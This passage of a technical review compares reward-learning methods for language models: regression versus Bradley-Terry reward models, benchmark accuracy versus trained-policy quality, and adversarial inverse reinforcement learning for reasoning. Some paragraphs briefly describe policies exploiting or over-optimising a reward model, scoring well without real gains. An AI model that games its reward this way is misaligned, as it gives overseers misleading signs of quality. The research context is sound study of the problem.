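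Researchers still develop new methods in small simulations. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adapts both kinds of learning to infer what people value and how they weigh one value against another. The two test cases are a firefighting task and route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, both with finite sets of states and actions. The study combines the two approaches and does not compare them.

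### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same responses

In language models, the reward model usually scores a complete response to a prompt, so each decision is one step long. People's judgments replace the ground-truth reward, and researchers have no formula for checking them. Researchers often evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which it gives the better response a higher score.

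Regression and Bradley-Terry training need different labels, which long made a fair comparison difficult. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better of the two responses, with no option to declare a tie, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

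Annotators' raw preferences agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these differed widely and the 22 per cent with no clear overall preference. Agreement rose to 0.878, and 6,766 pairs remained for training. The Bradley-Terry models therefore learned from cleaner labels than ordinary annotators supply. Annotators also consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons held information that the ratings lacked.

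All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. With Δ for the predicted score of the preferred response minus that of the other, m for the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), they are

- regular: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(Δ).

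If Δ is 1 and the annotators called the response "much better" (m = 3), the regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The regular loss does not depend on the strength of the preference. The margin loss pushes the scores apart until the gap is well above 3, while the scaled loss counts the pair three times.

The benchmark was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories.

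| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Difficult chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

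Regression on helpfulness beats regular Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but it beats the scaled version, which also learns how much better a response is, by only 0.3. That 0.3 is about nine pairs out of 2,985 if every pair counts equally, too few to establish a difference. Much of regression's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from more informative labels, as it may have in PointMaze. The order also depends on the category, since regular Bradley-Terry scores best on reasoning and worst on safety.

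The best reward model was trained with both methods in turn. After a further adjustment, it scored 94.1, and a language model trained on it with reinforcement learning scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts. Because this reward model combines the two methods, we cannot tell from the result which one trains better policies.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) later trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, starting from a range of language models, and found that regression won by a large margin, more clearly than in the earlier comparison. The gap was much smaller with stronger starting models, which agrees with the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Its Bradley-Terry models used only the direction of each preference, so regression again had more informative labels.

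The successor to the data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), trains reward models with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss and adds *generative* reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The generative method failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the researchers switched to a model already trained to reason. Whether a method works can therefore depend on the starting model.

Some studies use a synthetic oracle in language modelling too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) scores new reward models against an existing "golden" one, which it treats as the true reward. Ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models over five seeds. Comparing responses to different prompts also worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Lee and colleagues' analysis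 predicts this when differences within a context are small. But a golden reward model's standards may not vary between prompts as people's do, so human comparisons across prompts could be less useful.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad responses. A model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives a policy far less to learn from if its scores also contain noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's responses. If these differ substantially from the benchmark's, its accuracy there may be misleading.

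*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whether its scores predict how well reward models perform in actual use. The scores strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy on the benchmark was necessary but not sufficient, and results also depended on details of the training set-up. The study advises practitioners to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own system instead of copying the finished model. The difference between the two uses is consistent with over-optimisation, because choosing among a few responses puts less pressure on the reward than training does.

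Whichever of regression and Bradley-Terry has the higher RewardBench accuracy may not train the better policy. The same problem occurs in small tasks when a learned reward is close to the true reward by a distance measure but the policy trained on it earns a poor return. In those tasks, however, the experimenter can measure the true return.

Developers of a deployed system have to rely on substitutes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trains a chat model using a reward model that scores each response separately. It then evaluates the chat model with that reward model and a second one, which compares two responses and picks the better one. The second model makes it harder for the chat model to score well merely by exploiting the first. However, both reward models start from Llama 3.1 70B and are trained on the same preference data, so a fault in either could affect both.

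### Adversarial learning from worked solutions

Researchers have also applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to solve problems step by step. The demonstrations were worked solutions to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and difficult questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro). People wrote the GSM8K solutions, and language models wrote the rest.

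Their method, R-AIRL, alternates between training a classifier and training a policy, and it uses AIRL's formula to convert the classifier's output into a reward. Unlike AIRL's classifier, this one omits the policy's own action probability and the shaping term, which were meant to let AIRL recover a reward. It also learns to separate good solutions from bad ones, rather than simply the expert's from the policy's. A solution by the policy counts as good if its final answer matches the expert's and as bad otherwise. Deliberately corrupted expert solutions supply more bad examples.

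The main comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the expert solutions. Fanconi and colleagues also report results with an outcome reward, given by a program that checks the final answer. The table lists the percentage of test problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, in that order. The R-AIRL figures are for its "sparse" version, which scores only the end of the solution. The 95 per cent intervals range from ±1.3 to ±2.6 points.

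| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1 / 66.6 / 76.6 | 85.8 / 80.6 / 90.4 | 89.0 / 83.3 / 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 / 47.2 / 53.9 | 48.5 / 43.3 / 55.6 | 53.5 / 48.4 / 57.1 |
| MedReason | 65.4 / 79.5 / 67.4 | 67.1 / 77.6 / 68.9 | 69.2 / 82.8 / 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The gains on GSM8K are large, about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains are below 2 points and could be due to chance. The outcome reward does best in all nine cases.

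An ablation on a smaller model suggests that the answer labels matter most. The model solved 56 per cent of GSM8K problems with the labels, but only 31 per cent when the classifier was trained just to separate expert from policy. If the expert's answers are usually right, matching them is almost the same as passing the answer check, and a program could reward matches directly. This simpler baseline would use the same demonstrations, and the outcome reward results suggest it would do at least as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for labels derived from demonstrations than for adversarial learning.

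Versions that scored more of the solution were less stable. The "dense" version, which scores every token, brought Qwen2.5-7B down to 38.4 per cent on GSM8K, far below its score after supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues observed runs in which the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in correct answers. For both their method and the baselines, they kept the checkpoint that got the most validation problems right. This limits the damage from over-optimisation but requires problems with known answers.

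Using the frozen reward to choose among 16 solutions gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points. It also helped in all 18 tests where the reward model scored solutions from another policy, including some where it had been trained on a different subject. These results are more encouraging than AIRL's transfer results in PointMaze, but choosing among 16 solutions is a much less demanding test than training a new policy, and these solutions came from models that could already solve many of the problems.

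None of these language-model studies compares all three methods. The HelpSteer2 comparisons don't include an adversarial method, and the R-AIRL study doesn't compare its method with a regression or preference reward. The studies' scores also measure different things, since RewardBench counts correctly ranked pairs and the reasoning tests count solved problems.
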